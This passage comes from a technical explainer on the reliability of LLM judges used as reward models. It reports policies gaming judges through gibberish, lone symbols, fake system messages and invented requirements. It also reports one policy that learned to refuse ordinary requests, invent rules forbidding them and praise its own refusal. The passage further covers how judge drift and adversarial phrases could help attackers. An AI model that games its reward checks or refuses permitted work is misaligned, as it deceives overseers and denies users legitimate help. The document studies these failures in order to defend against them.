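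The run that used the better reviewer went worse. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's labels for the same policy's answers became less favourable. The policy had learned to write single symbols or long strings of gibberish, which the program correctly rejected but the reviewer then accepted. This confirms the earlier worry about appeals to a language model.

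The original reviewer had weaknesses too. It accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time, while the fine-tuned reviewer accepted them 29.5% and 10.6% of the time. These rates are too similar to explain why the policy exploited only the fine-tuned reviewer. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original's flaws.

### Which weakness comes first

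Lyu and colleagues had a simpler explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so the two rates should be multiplied. They call the share of answers in which the policy produces a pattern its propensity. The exposure of a pattern is then the number of times per training step that the judge should reward it:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

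Take a run with 256 answers per step and two patterns:

| | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern X | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1 |
| Pattern Y | 1% | 90% | 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 |

The policy will probably exploit X first because X earns more reward per step at the start, even though an audit of the judge alone would rank Y first.

#### The experiment

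The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the task was maths problems with whole-number answers. A program, which the policy could not influence, checked which answers were really correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of bad answer, including lone symbols, gibberish, empty openings, fake system messages and bare claims that the answer is correct.

The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers planted them. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with bad answers showing the patterns, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies, so that each pattern had each share once. This let them separate how often the policy wrote a pattern from how readily the judge accepted it.

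Before each run, the team measured both rates and recorded the exposures. Training lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt, and the judge's verdict as the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that used it and passed the judge despite being wrong had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 paired four judges with each of the three starting policies, on either hard or easy problems. Another nine paired three more judges with each policy on hard problems. The last three were controls with no planted answers.

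#### The results

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern predicted | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one. By that measure, the false-positive rate alone does almost as well as exposure, probably because many patterns hardly ever fooled the judge and were easy to rule out. Exposure has a clearer advantage when several patterns could plausibly win. In five of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

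The judges' overall accuracy was a worse predictor than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.379. The study included both of Huang and colleagues' judges, and the fine-tuned one was again more accurate than the original (0.979 against 0.933). On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted one symbol on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. Huang and colleagues had averaged over a family of symbols, which hid this difference.

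The 12 successes out of 12 are limited evidence, because those runs started from only three fine-tuned policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs from six new starting policies, each with two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors would make different predictions. Exposure was right in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have been wrong in four, and propensity alone in the other two.

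Exposure also roughly predicted the timing of exploitation. The fit to the main runs puts it at about step 90 for pattern X, though anything from half to nearly twice that would be unsurprising. Exposure is worse at predicting which pattern the policy ends up using. In three of the six additional runs, the other planted pattern had replaced the first by step 300, and each time the replacement had the higher false-positive rate. Once X fills most groups, an answer has to pass more often than X does to earn a positive advantage, and Y can do that if the policy still writes it occasionally.

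#### Why it happened only on hard problems

Four judges each had three matched pairs of runs, with one run in each pair on hard problems and the other on easy ones. Exploitation occurred in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems. It occurred in none of the runs on easy problems, even for patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4.

The untrained policy solved the hard problems 17% of the time and the easy ones 76% of the time. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

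Exposure leaves this out, so Lyu and colleagues also calculated a score that takes it into account. If q is the share of all answers the judge accepts at the start:

score = propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For the two invented patterns, with q at 21% on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, this gives:

| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern X | 0.019 | −0.002 |
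| Pattern Y | 0.017 | 0.005 |

On easy problems, X passes slightly less often than an average answer, so training discourages it. Y still gains, but at about a third of its rate on hard problems. This score reached an AUROC of 0.993 in the core runs, higher than exposure's, although it was a secondary analysis. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

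Developers often prefer hard problems because a policy that already solves nearly everything has little left to learn, but a bad judge does the most harm on hard problems.

#### What the planted answers leave open

None of the three control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps. At the policy's natural propensity, the total exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every bad answer. Every pattern exploited in the main runs had an exposure of at least 1.92, about 70 times as much. In those runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would likely include by accident.

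The study is therefore good evidence about which available weakness a policy finds first, but only weak evidence about how often an ordinary policy finds one at all. It used one small policy, one kind of maths problem and 14 patterns researchers already knew about. A larger policy might find a pattern outside those 14.

Still, the controls are not very reassuring. Huang and colleagues' policy took about 450 iterations to exploit its judge, so a 300-step control might have been too short. Neither that policy nor the one in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run had any planted answers.

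### When a stronger judge misses it too

A developer cannot always rely on a stronger model to check the judge. GPT-4o detected that Huang and colleagues' policy had gone wrong, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case in which this kind of check failed badly.

Smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that served as the standard. These judges then supplied the rewards for policies that answered general requests, for which no program can check the answers. Some judges gave a score straight away, while others reasoned in writing first.

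Policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned almost the maximum reward, but gpt-oss-120b scored them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps, so on those scores alone the training appeared to have worked.

The researchers then read 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added a note praising the refusal. The policy had never trained against gpt-oss-120b, but the small judge it trained against had learned from that model's reasoning and apparently shared its weakness. Policies trained against judges that hadn't learned from the reasoning failed in the more familiar way, which gpt-oss-120b could detect.

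The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. People would be unlikely to prefer a refusal to write a story, so a few human labels would have exposed the problem. The result casts some doubt on training studies that rely on another language model for their final comparison.

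### Absolute and comparative rewards in training

Comparative scoring is less vulnerable than absolute scoring to some fixed adversarial phrases, but this doesn't show that a comparative judge is safer to train on. No published experiment appears to have trained the same text policy on absolute and comparative labels from the same judge, with everything else held equal.

In a small additional experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded each answer according to how many others in its group it beat. As with absolute scores, the policy exploited the judge that did not reason, and learned to write deceptive answers with the one that did. Some of its tricks were specific to comparison. For example, it made up requirements that its own answer met and added them to the user's request. GPT-4.1 then penalised the other answer for ignoring them.

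On Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, this policy scored 86.2%, compared with 39.1% for the policy trained on absolute scores. The gap doesn't prove that comparative training is more dangerous, because the comparative judge was larger and Arena-Hard itself uses comparisons, so the test resembled this policy's training. Eight answers make 28 pairs to compare, so comparative training also took about six times as long on the same hardware, and the researchers didn't take it further for that reason.

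The best-controlled evidence comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained on the same reward model's scores in two ways, either using them directly or first converting each one into the share of other images in the group that the image outscored. Using the scores directly made the images drift toward a dark style that the reward model scored highly. Converting them first reduced this drift considerably.

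One possible reason is that winning shares limit the effect of a single extreme score. If one of eight images scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage approaches 2.47. When the eight images are ranked by winning share with no ties, the top image's advantage is 1.43, however large its lead. This slows an exploit, but an image that beats all the others still gets the highest reward. This reasoning also doesn't cover a judge that actually looks at two answers together.

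*You Only Judge Once* (2026), which trained models that answer questions about images, attributes instability to absolute rewards. Two of its four runs with a reward model that scored one answer at a time went wrong, and in one the policy wrote only exclamation marks. But the training settings also mattered. In another run, a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the worst problems but somewhat reduced answer quality.

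### Repairing the judge

The simplest fix is a rule that rejects a known bad answer. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. In two of them, they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one instead, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. A rule is worth having, but it is unlikely to be enough for a judge with several weaknesses.

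Changing the judge's instructions is also easy but unreliable. gpt-oss-120b still accepted the fake refusals after Liu and colleagues added rules aimed specifically at them. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b made a smaller judge more accurate but did not stop policies from exploiting it. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason before deciding and took a majority vote over five attempts. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

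#### Training on bad answers

Zhao and colleagues had more success with retraining. They started with 160,000 answers labelled as correct or incorrect and added 20,000 bad ones, made by cutting solutions off after the first sentence, which usually restates the problem without solving it. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set and called them Master-RMs. The smaller one accepted the ten empty answers 0.1% of the time on average, although none of the ten had appeared in its training data.

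Most of that improvement may not have come from the extra examples. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model but was trained only on the original 160,000 answers, already had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Its different prompt may also explain part of that drop. The extra examples helped mainly in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The loss in accuracy was small. On one benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, the smaller Master-RM scored 94.5%, compared with 95.0% for Multi-sub RM. On a harder version, it scored 84.4%, compared with 82.5%. But all these tests used fixed answers, so they don't show how well the judge would work against a policy that keeps producing new ones.

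Fine-tuning can also make a judge easier to exploit, as it did for Huang and colleagues. Their fine-tuned judge wrote out its reasoning before deciding, whereas the Master-RMs answer only yes or no. xVerify, which also gives its verdict directly, performed well in both studies that trained policies against it. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout Huang and colleagues' run, and Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in any of their six runs with it.

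Huang and colleagues recommend this kind of judge, arguing that a judge that writes out its reasoning can be misled at more points. That may be right for maths, where the judge compares a short answer with a known solution. However, xVerify also differs from the other judges in its training data. In Liu and colleagues' runs on general requests, the judges that gave scores directly were exploited every time, so a direct verdict isn't enough to protect a judge when there is no reference answer.

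#### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a judge learns not to score an altered answer above the original. Tamber and colleagues trained their reward models on a mixture of typing errors, word changes, inserted sentences and small changes to the model's internal representation of the text. They then attacked the models by editing each bad answer up to 512 times to try to make it outscore a good one.

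| Alteration | Success before training | Success after training | Average edits before | Average edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and repeated or missing words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Token changes guided by the reward model itself | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Word changes suggested by another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| An unrelated sentence inserted in a good answer | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

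The last row counts any increase in score as a success, so it isn't comparable with the others. Training worked best against the kinds of alteration it included. It hardly changed the success rate of plausible word changes from another language model, though these took more edits. Teaching a model to ignore token changes also gave little protection against inserted sentences.

The earlier finding that this training improved ordinary accuracy held for the models that search for and rank documents, but not for the reward models, whose average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. That drop is small, and the main drawback is probably the work of generating altered texts and training on them.

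Tamber and colleagues also trained policies with the repaired reward models, which gives more relevant evidence than tests on fixed answers alone. These policies moved less far from their starting point than policies trained with the original reward model, a sign of less reward hacking. In direct comparisons, a judge preferred the new policies' answers about 46% of the time and the original policies' answers 40–43% of the time. The rest were ties. The difference was statistically significant but modest, and the judge was another language model, Gemini 3 Flash.

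## Judge drift and why it matters for security

Adversarial training repairs a judge by changing it, so a developer has to test the judge again afterwards. Judges also change without any attempt to repair them. Judge drift is a change over time in how well a judge's labels match the intended human standard. It can happen because the judge changes, because the texts it labels change while the judge stays the same, or because people change their minds about what makes a good answer.

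Suppose a developer tests a judge on 200 answers to cookery questions, and the judge agrees with people's labels 90% of the time. Three months later the developer repeats the test, asks people to label the old answers again, and has them label 200 new ones. In this invented example, the pattern of agreement depends on what has changed:

| What changed | Old answers, old human labels | Old answers, new human labels | New answers, new human labels |
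|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The supplier updated the judge | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The policy started writing much longer answers | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| People started to expect a food-safety warning | 90% | 75% | 75% |

A fixed test set gives only the first column of figures, so it can detect only the updated judge. In the last two rows, the judge and the test set are unchanged, so the result varies only randomly.

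A fixed test set can also mislead a developer when the human standard changes. If the developer adds the food-safety warning to the judge's prompt, the judge agrees with the old labels less often, and a correct edit looks like a fault. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) therefore recommends having people relabel the test set periodically.

### When the judge changes

Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured changes in ChatGPT's behaviour in 2023, early evidence that the model behind a commercial service can change while people are using it. Later studies have looked at judges directly. Li scored about 1,500 chat responses and about 1,500 summaries with Gemini 3.1 Pro, then again with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on nearly every criterion.

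Editing the prompt had a larger effect. When Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to score more strictly, the average overall score for summaries fell by 0.23. The two prompts produced the same score for only 26% of summaries, although they ranked the summaries similarly.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) found that a newer version of a judge can be either stricter or more lenient than its predecessor when judging machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by about 0.7.

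The update from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse, because the new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each score, and when asked to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Someone who read only the justifications would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The new version also still distinguished good code reviews from bad ones, so a test on that task would not have revealed the fault either.

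The update also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Zhang and Yang attribute only 14 percentage points of this to the change of version, because two runs of the same version often disagreed as well. For Gemma, the change of version accounted for 35 points.

A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on four datasets. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

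A fixed test set reveals that a judge has changed only if it contains the kind of text that the judge now labels differently. Ding and colleagues tried to block their harmful rubric edits by requiring each edited rubric to pass a second benchmark. This reduced the loss of accuracy in one case from 9.5 to 4.3 percentage points, but in the worst case the loss remained 27.9 points. Safety judges are sensitive to a rubric's wording even when nobody intends harm, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

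### When the texts or the standard change

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the judge stays the same and the models it assesses improve. They trained judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from older, weaker models, then tested the judges on pairs from newer, stronger models.

On difficult maths problems, every judge did worse on the newer answers. Retraining the judges on newer answers consistently helped, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused part of the drop. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, which could explain some of it. Judges trained on newer answers coped fairly well with older ones.

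The standard people use to judge outputs can change without anyone announcing a new policy. Ding and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and cite a 2024 paper by Shankar and colleagues, *Who Validates the Validators?*, among other work. People who set up a judge typically write some criteria, look at cases where they disagree with the judge, and revise the criteria. Labels from before and after a revision may therefore follow different standards, even if the same people did the labelling.

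### The PromptOps study

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses "judge drift" more narrowly, to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human standard when the cases it assesses change. The paper's experiment tested whether a program could restore agreement by repeatedly revising the judge's prompt.

The researchers used conversations between customers and shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5. In each run, a judge scored 500 conversation turns in sequence, and the program revised the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. To induce drift, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214, in three ways they call Low-First, Split and Easy. All the conversations came from the same benchmark, so the experiment covers a change in how many good and bad conversations the judge sees, but not a new kind of conversation.

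Kleinkop and colleagues report the judge's error, which is the average distance in points between its score and the human score, instead of a rate of agreement. The table compares the original prompt with one of the revision methods, which rewrites only the rubric, using GPT-5.4-nano as the judge. The paper gives each revised prompt's improvement as a percentage of the original prompt's error, so an error of 0.36 after a 55% improvement implies an original error of 0.36 / (1 − 0.55), or 0.8. The original errors in the table are approximate because this calculation uses medians.

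| Change in the scores | Original prompt, before → just after | Revised rubric, before → just after | Revised rubric, after the next revision | Revised rubric, final turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-First | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.37 → 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Split | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.36 → 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Easy | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

With the original prompt, the judge moved closer to the human scores in two of the three cases, so only the Easy change caused drift as the study defines it. The Gemma 4 judge showed a similar pattern. Its errors stayed roughly constant for Low-First and Split but rose from about 0.7 to 0.9 for Easy. The largest losses came after earlier revisions had fitted the rubric to the old mix of scores. Kleinkop and colleagues also suspect this kind of specialisation but don't claim to have proved it.

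The first revision after the change often failed to help, possibly because the program chose between rubrics using only data from before the change. At turn 265, it proposed new rubrics using turns 164 to 265 but selected one using turns 96 to 163. Other methods were less fragile. One that revised the whole prompt and then added worked examples had an error of 0.58 just after the Split change, compared with 1.10 for the rewritten rubric.

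By the final turns, all 12 combinations of judge and revision method did better than the original prompt. For Low-First, the typical improvement was between 11% and 34% with GPT-5.4-nano and between 32% and 51% with Gemma 4. Most combinations didn't regain the lead they had held before the change. Some of the improvement may also come from the weakness of the original prompt, which covered only bias, while the benchmark also includes toxicity and personalisation.

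Revising prompts this way uses many tokens. In tests without an induced change, the most accurate method for Gemma 4 used about 18.7 million tokens per run, or 37,000 per conversation turn. A larger version of the method used 26.3 million tokens and did no better.

The human labels would probably cost more. The program received a human score for every turn as soon as the judge had scored it, and a developer with that many labels would hardly need the judge. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback would be sparser, slower and less reliable, so the experiment shows that recalibration can work under very favourable conditions.

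### How drift could help an attacker

The PromptOps experiment had no attacker, and the argument that drift matters for security is largely inference from experiments on other questions.

When a developer finds that a judge resists a manipulation, the result applies to one version of the judge with one prompt. The best evidence that resistance changes between versions comes from Zhang and Yang, who gave judges authoritative-looking notes about defects that belonged to a different proposal. The notes lowered sound proposals' scores by 0.95 points with Qwen 3.5 but by 0.30 with Qwen 3.6. With both versions of Gemma, the drop was about 0.27.

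In these tests, the Qwen update made the judge harder to mislead. It is reasonable to infer that another update could make a judge easier to mislead, since Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original but easier to exploit. A more direct test would be to try the same universal adversarial phrase on successive versions of one judge, which none of these studies did.

An update partway through labelling can also leave one dataset with labels from two different judges. In the earlier bread example, answer A is better and has an expected score of 4.05 out of 5, against 3.35 for B. Li's stricter prompt lowered scores for summaries by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.92 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the developer adopts a prompt that lowers scores by the same amount after scoring B but before scoring A, A's expected score falls to 3.13, below B's.

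When a preference pair is built from absolute scores and a different version of the judge scored each answer, the difference in leniency between the versions acts like the fixed bonus from an adversarial phrase. Comparing both answers in a single call avoids this error. An attacker who knew when the judge would change could try to have text scored by the more lenient version, though few attackers would have that much control over timing.

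A developer might also mistake a real manipulation for a judge update. Huang and colleagues' policy received sharply higher rewards once it had learned to write gibberish that fooled the judge. If the supplier had released a more lenient judge that same week, the developer could easily have blamed the update. Li warns of the same mistake with ordinary faults, where a team dismisses the alarm as "just the judge" and ships a worse product. Even Li's test for distinguishing judge changes from product changes reports a judge change when both have changed, so a developer who stops investigating there could miss the manipulation.

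The last danger is that a developer recalibrates the judge on recent texts that already contain a manipulation. Whether this makes the judge worse depends on the labels. If careful people have marked the manipulated answers down, recalibration should teach the judge to do the same. If the labels come from users' thumbs-up clicks or from another language model, flattering answers may have good labels, and the judge may learn to reward flattery.

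Ding and colleagues' experiment comes closest to showing this. To produce harmful rubrics, they presented some of the judge's correct verdicts as mistakes. The model that rewrote the rubrics had no indication that these labels were false, and it tried to fix the supposed mistakes. However, Ding and colleagues also selected the rubrics that did the most damage, which an ordinary recalibration would not do.

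Replacing the judge model doesn't necessarily restore accuracy. One rubric written to mislead Qwen3-14B also lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the target texts from 82.2% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-V3's from 73.1% to 54.3%.

### Is drift just a quality problem?

One could argue that drift is an ordinary maintenance problem, in which judges change, people notice that the labels have become less accurate, and they fix the judge. None of the studies discussed here documents anyone exploiting judge drift outside an experiment, and the changes to Mistral, Qwen and GPT look like side effects of normal development. An attack of this kind would also be hard to recognise, because it would look much like ordinary drift.

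The objection is largely right about where drift comes from. It is less convincing about how much harm drift does, because quality checks usually measure average accuracy, which can rise even if an update makes the judge accept any answer containing some rare phrase. Such an update may still be worthwhile if the judge's labels only go into a report, but the phrase may become much more common if a policy trains on the labels or outside authors can see which texts pass.

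Drift is a quality problem that becomes a security problem when a person or training process can adapt to the judge's new mistakes. A developer should test a changed judge against known manipulations as well as for accuracy. Ordinary quality checks are probably enough if nobody trains on the judge's labels and no author can influence them.

### Pinning a version

A developer can try to stop a judge from changing by pinning it, which means choosing one version and continuing to use it. With an open model, the developer can download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and keep them. Zhang and Yang identified the exact version of each open model by a hash, a short code calculated from its files. With a commercial model, the developer asks for a dated version and has to trust the supplier not to change it. Zhang and Yang caution that a dated version doesn't guarantee that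 the weights stay the same.

The evidence that suppliers silently change dated model versions is weak. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) tested a dated version of GPT-4o by measuring how far an AI agent's learned preferences carried over from one type of task to another. The carry-over was strong in all eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that OpenAI had silently updated the model.

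However, the requests went through a third-party service, and the effect returned when Liu repeated the test through a different service in late June. A fault in the first service could also have produced eight results of exactly zero. The paper calls the repeat an official replication in one place but says in another that nobody had attempted one. The case is a reason to check a pinned commercial judge occasionally, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed the model.

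A pinned judge also doesn't always give the same answer. Zhang and Yang's open judges ranked proposals somewhat differently when scoring them a second time with identical weights. The texts being judged and the human standard can also change while the judge stays fixed. Singh and colleagues' judges had fixed weights and still did worse on answers from newer models.

Pinning the judge has a security drawback because it gives attackers a fixed target. If the judge is an open model, anyone can download the same version and search indefinitely for a phrase that fools it. A phrase that works will keep working until the developer changes the judge. The policy also trains against a fixed target, and if training resumes with the same judge, the policy can keep exploiting any weakness it had already learned to exploit.

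On balance, it seems better to pin the judge to one version while labelling a dataset or completing a training run, and to replace it only between runs, after testing the new version with the prompt it will use. An unplanned update mixes labels from two versions and makes earlier robustness tests less useful. An update removes a weakness only if the new version doesn't share it, and strings found on a small Qwen3 model in 2025 or later often worked on larger ones from the same family.

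## What held-out human labels can and cannot show

A developer needs held-out human labels to test a new judge before a training run. These labels show how well the judge agrees with people on ordinary text, but they show little about how it handles a rare manipulation unless the developer adds examples of that manipulation to the test.

### Building the set

Suppose a judge passes or fails a policy's answers to cookery questions. Cooking experts should first write down what earns a pass, then label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends at least three experts, and an odd number so there is always a majority. Two experts can reveal a disagreement but not settle it, and a judge built on one expert's labels inherits that person's biases. A lone expert can at least relabel a random 10% of the answers a week later, without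 looking at the first labels. If the two sets differ, the criteria are probably unclear.

The same guide suggests having a model write the first labels and experts correct them. This is a poor way to make held-out labels, because people who start from a model's verdict may leave its mistakes uncorrected, and the labels are then no longer an independent check.

Raters can disagree because they read the task differently, because one of them made a slip, or because both labels seem reasonable and the form allows only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) simulated all three causes in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Decisions based on one rating per item differed from those of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. They designed the simulated raters to disagree a lot, so the figure may well be lower on real tasks. Collecting three ratings per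 item improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. When the form let raters say that both labels were reasonable, one rating per item worked as well as three without that option.

The way a developer combines ratings can also change which judge looks best. In a test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Mistral Small on the usual measure, agreement with the most common human label. Guerdan and colleagues then assumed that 30% of the raters who had chosen "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". On that assumption, Sonnet's decisions matched people's on 55% of comments and Mistral Small's on 84%. The true share of raters who would have accepted both labels is unknown because the form didn't include that question.

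The held-out answers need to come from the same source as the text the judge will label. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had judges grade 224 solutions by school pupils and 224 by language models to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score exactly on 67.6% of the model-written solutions but only 37.7% of the pupils'. A developer who filters web pages therefore shouldn't rely on a judge's results on model-written text, and a developer who trains a policy should test the judge on human-labelled answers from that policy.

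The held-out set also needs enough answers at each score level, particularly around any cut-off. Deng and colleagues found that their judge's accuracy fell from 76% with two possible labels to 57% with five. A judge that separates good answers from bad ones may still be unreliable at telling a 3 from a 4.

Results for separate topics matter too. Li simulated a mild drop in a product's quality on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, but one that tracked each topic separately did.

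The labels have to stay out of the judge's training data and its prompt. Chrome's guide suggests putting a few expert-labelled answers in the prompt as examples, then rewriting the prompt until the judge does well on the rest. Both uses are sensible, but labels used either way are no longer held out. The guide rightly keeps fresh answers for a final test, but 15 to 20 are too few.

### Agreement and the two kinds of error

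Suppose people label 200 of the cookery answers, and half of them deserve to pass:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| People fail | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The judge and the people agree on 90 + 80 = 170 answers, so raw agreement is 85%. Some of that would happen by luck. People pass 50% of the answers and the judge passes 55%, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would agree 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the judge covers:

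kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

The false-acceptance rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of bad answers that the judge accepted, which is 20/100 = 20%. The false-rejection rate is 10/100 = 10%. Chrome's guide instead treats a fail as the "positive" result, so its false positives are good answers that the judge rejected.

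Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge. The table shows what happens when 90% of the answers are good, first with the same error rates and then with a judge that passes everything:

| | Half good | 90% good | 90% good, judge passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0 |
| False-acceptance rate | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| False-rejection rate | 10% | 10% | 0% |

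The useless judge has the highest raw agreement. Kappa shows that this judge is useless, but it also makes the first judge look worse in the second column, although the first judge's error rates haven't changed. Chrome for Developers asks for a kappa of at least 0.61 between experts. A developer who applied that threshold to the first judge would accept it on one set and reject it on the other.

Kappa also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a false-acceptance rate of 43% when it assessed proposed design changes. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for conservative judgements raised its kappa from 0.40 to 0.48. The judge in *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026) was too strict. It graded how relevant skills were to an AI agent's task, and people gave the higher grade in 100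 of the 108 cases where they disagreed with it.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, consistent wrong acceptances did more damage to training than consistent wrong rejections. A developer should therefore report both rates, with the number of answers used to calculate each.

### How many labels

For a random sample of n labels with agreement p, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

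Turned around, this gives the number of labels for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

At 85% agreement, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or about 196 labels. A margin of 3 points requires about 545. Halving the margin requires four times as many labels. Chrome's final test had 20 answers, which gives a margin of about 16 points, so the result could hardly distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one.

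Estimating the error rates as precisely as overall agreement takes more labels, because each rate is calculated from only some of the answers. If 10% of the answers are bad, a random sample of 196 contains about 20 bad ones, and a false-acceptance rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes 246 bad answers, which means labelling roughly 2,460 randomly sampled answers.

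A cheaper option is to include extra answers that are likely to be bad, such as answers from a weaker model, though a weak model's mistakes may be easier to spot. The developer could instead choose extra answers based on the judge's verdicts, but would then have to weight the results to correct for that selection. Otherwise, a sample mostly of answers the judge rejected would make the judge's false-acceptance rate look too low.

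### Rare manipulations and planted probes

Suppose that 0.5% of the texts in a dataset contain a phrase that makes the judge pass anything. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is:

0.995³⁰⁰ = 0.22

The sample would contain 1.5 texts with the phrase on average, and 22% of the time it would contain none. Each wrong verdict lowers agreement by a third of a percentage point, but the margin of error at 85% agreement is 4 points, so nobody could detect the phrase from the agreement figure.

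Measuring how a judge responds to a rare phrase may take a very large random sample. If the phrase appears in about 1 in 200 texts, a sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including it at least once. But measuring the judge's response might take 50 examples, which would require about 10,000 texts.

Making the examples is far cheaper. A planted probe is an item built so that the developer already knows the correct label. In the earlier bread example, answer B wrongly blames dry air for staleness. Adding a known adversarial phrase doesn't make B correct, so the judge should still fail it. The developer can add the phrase to 100 answers that the judge rejected without it and count how many the judge now passes.

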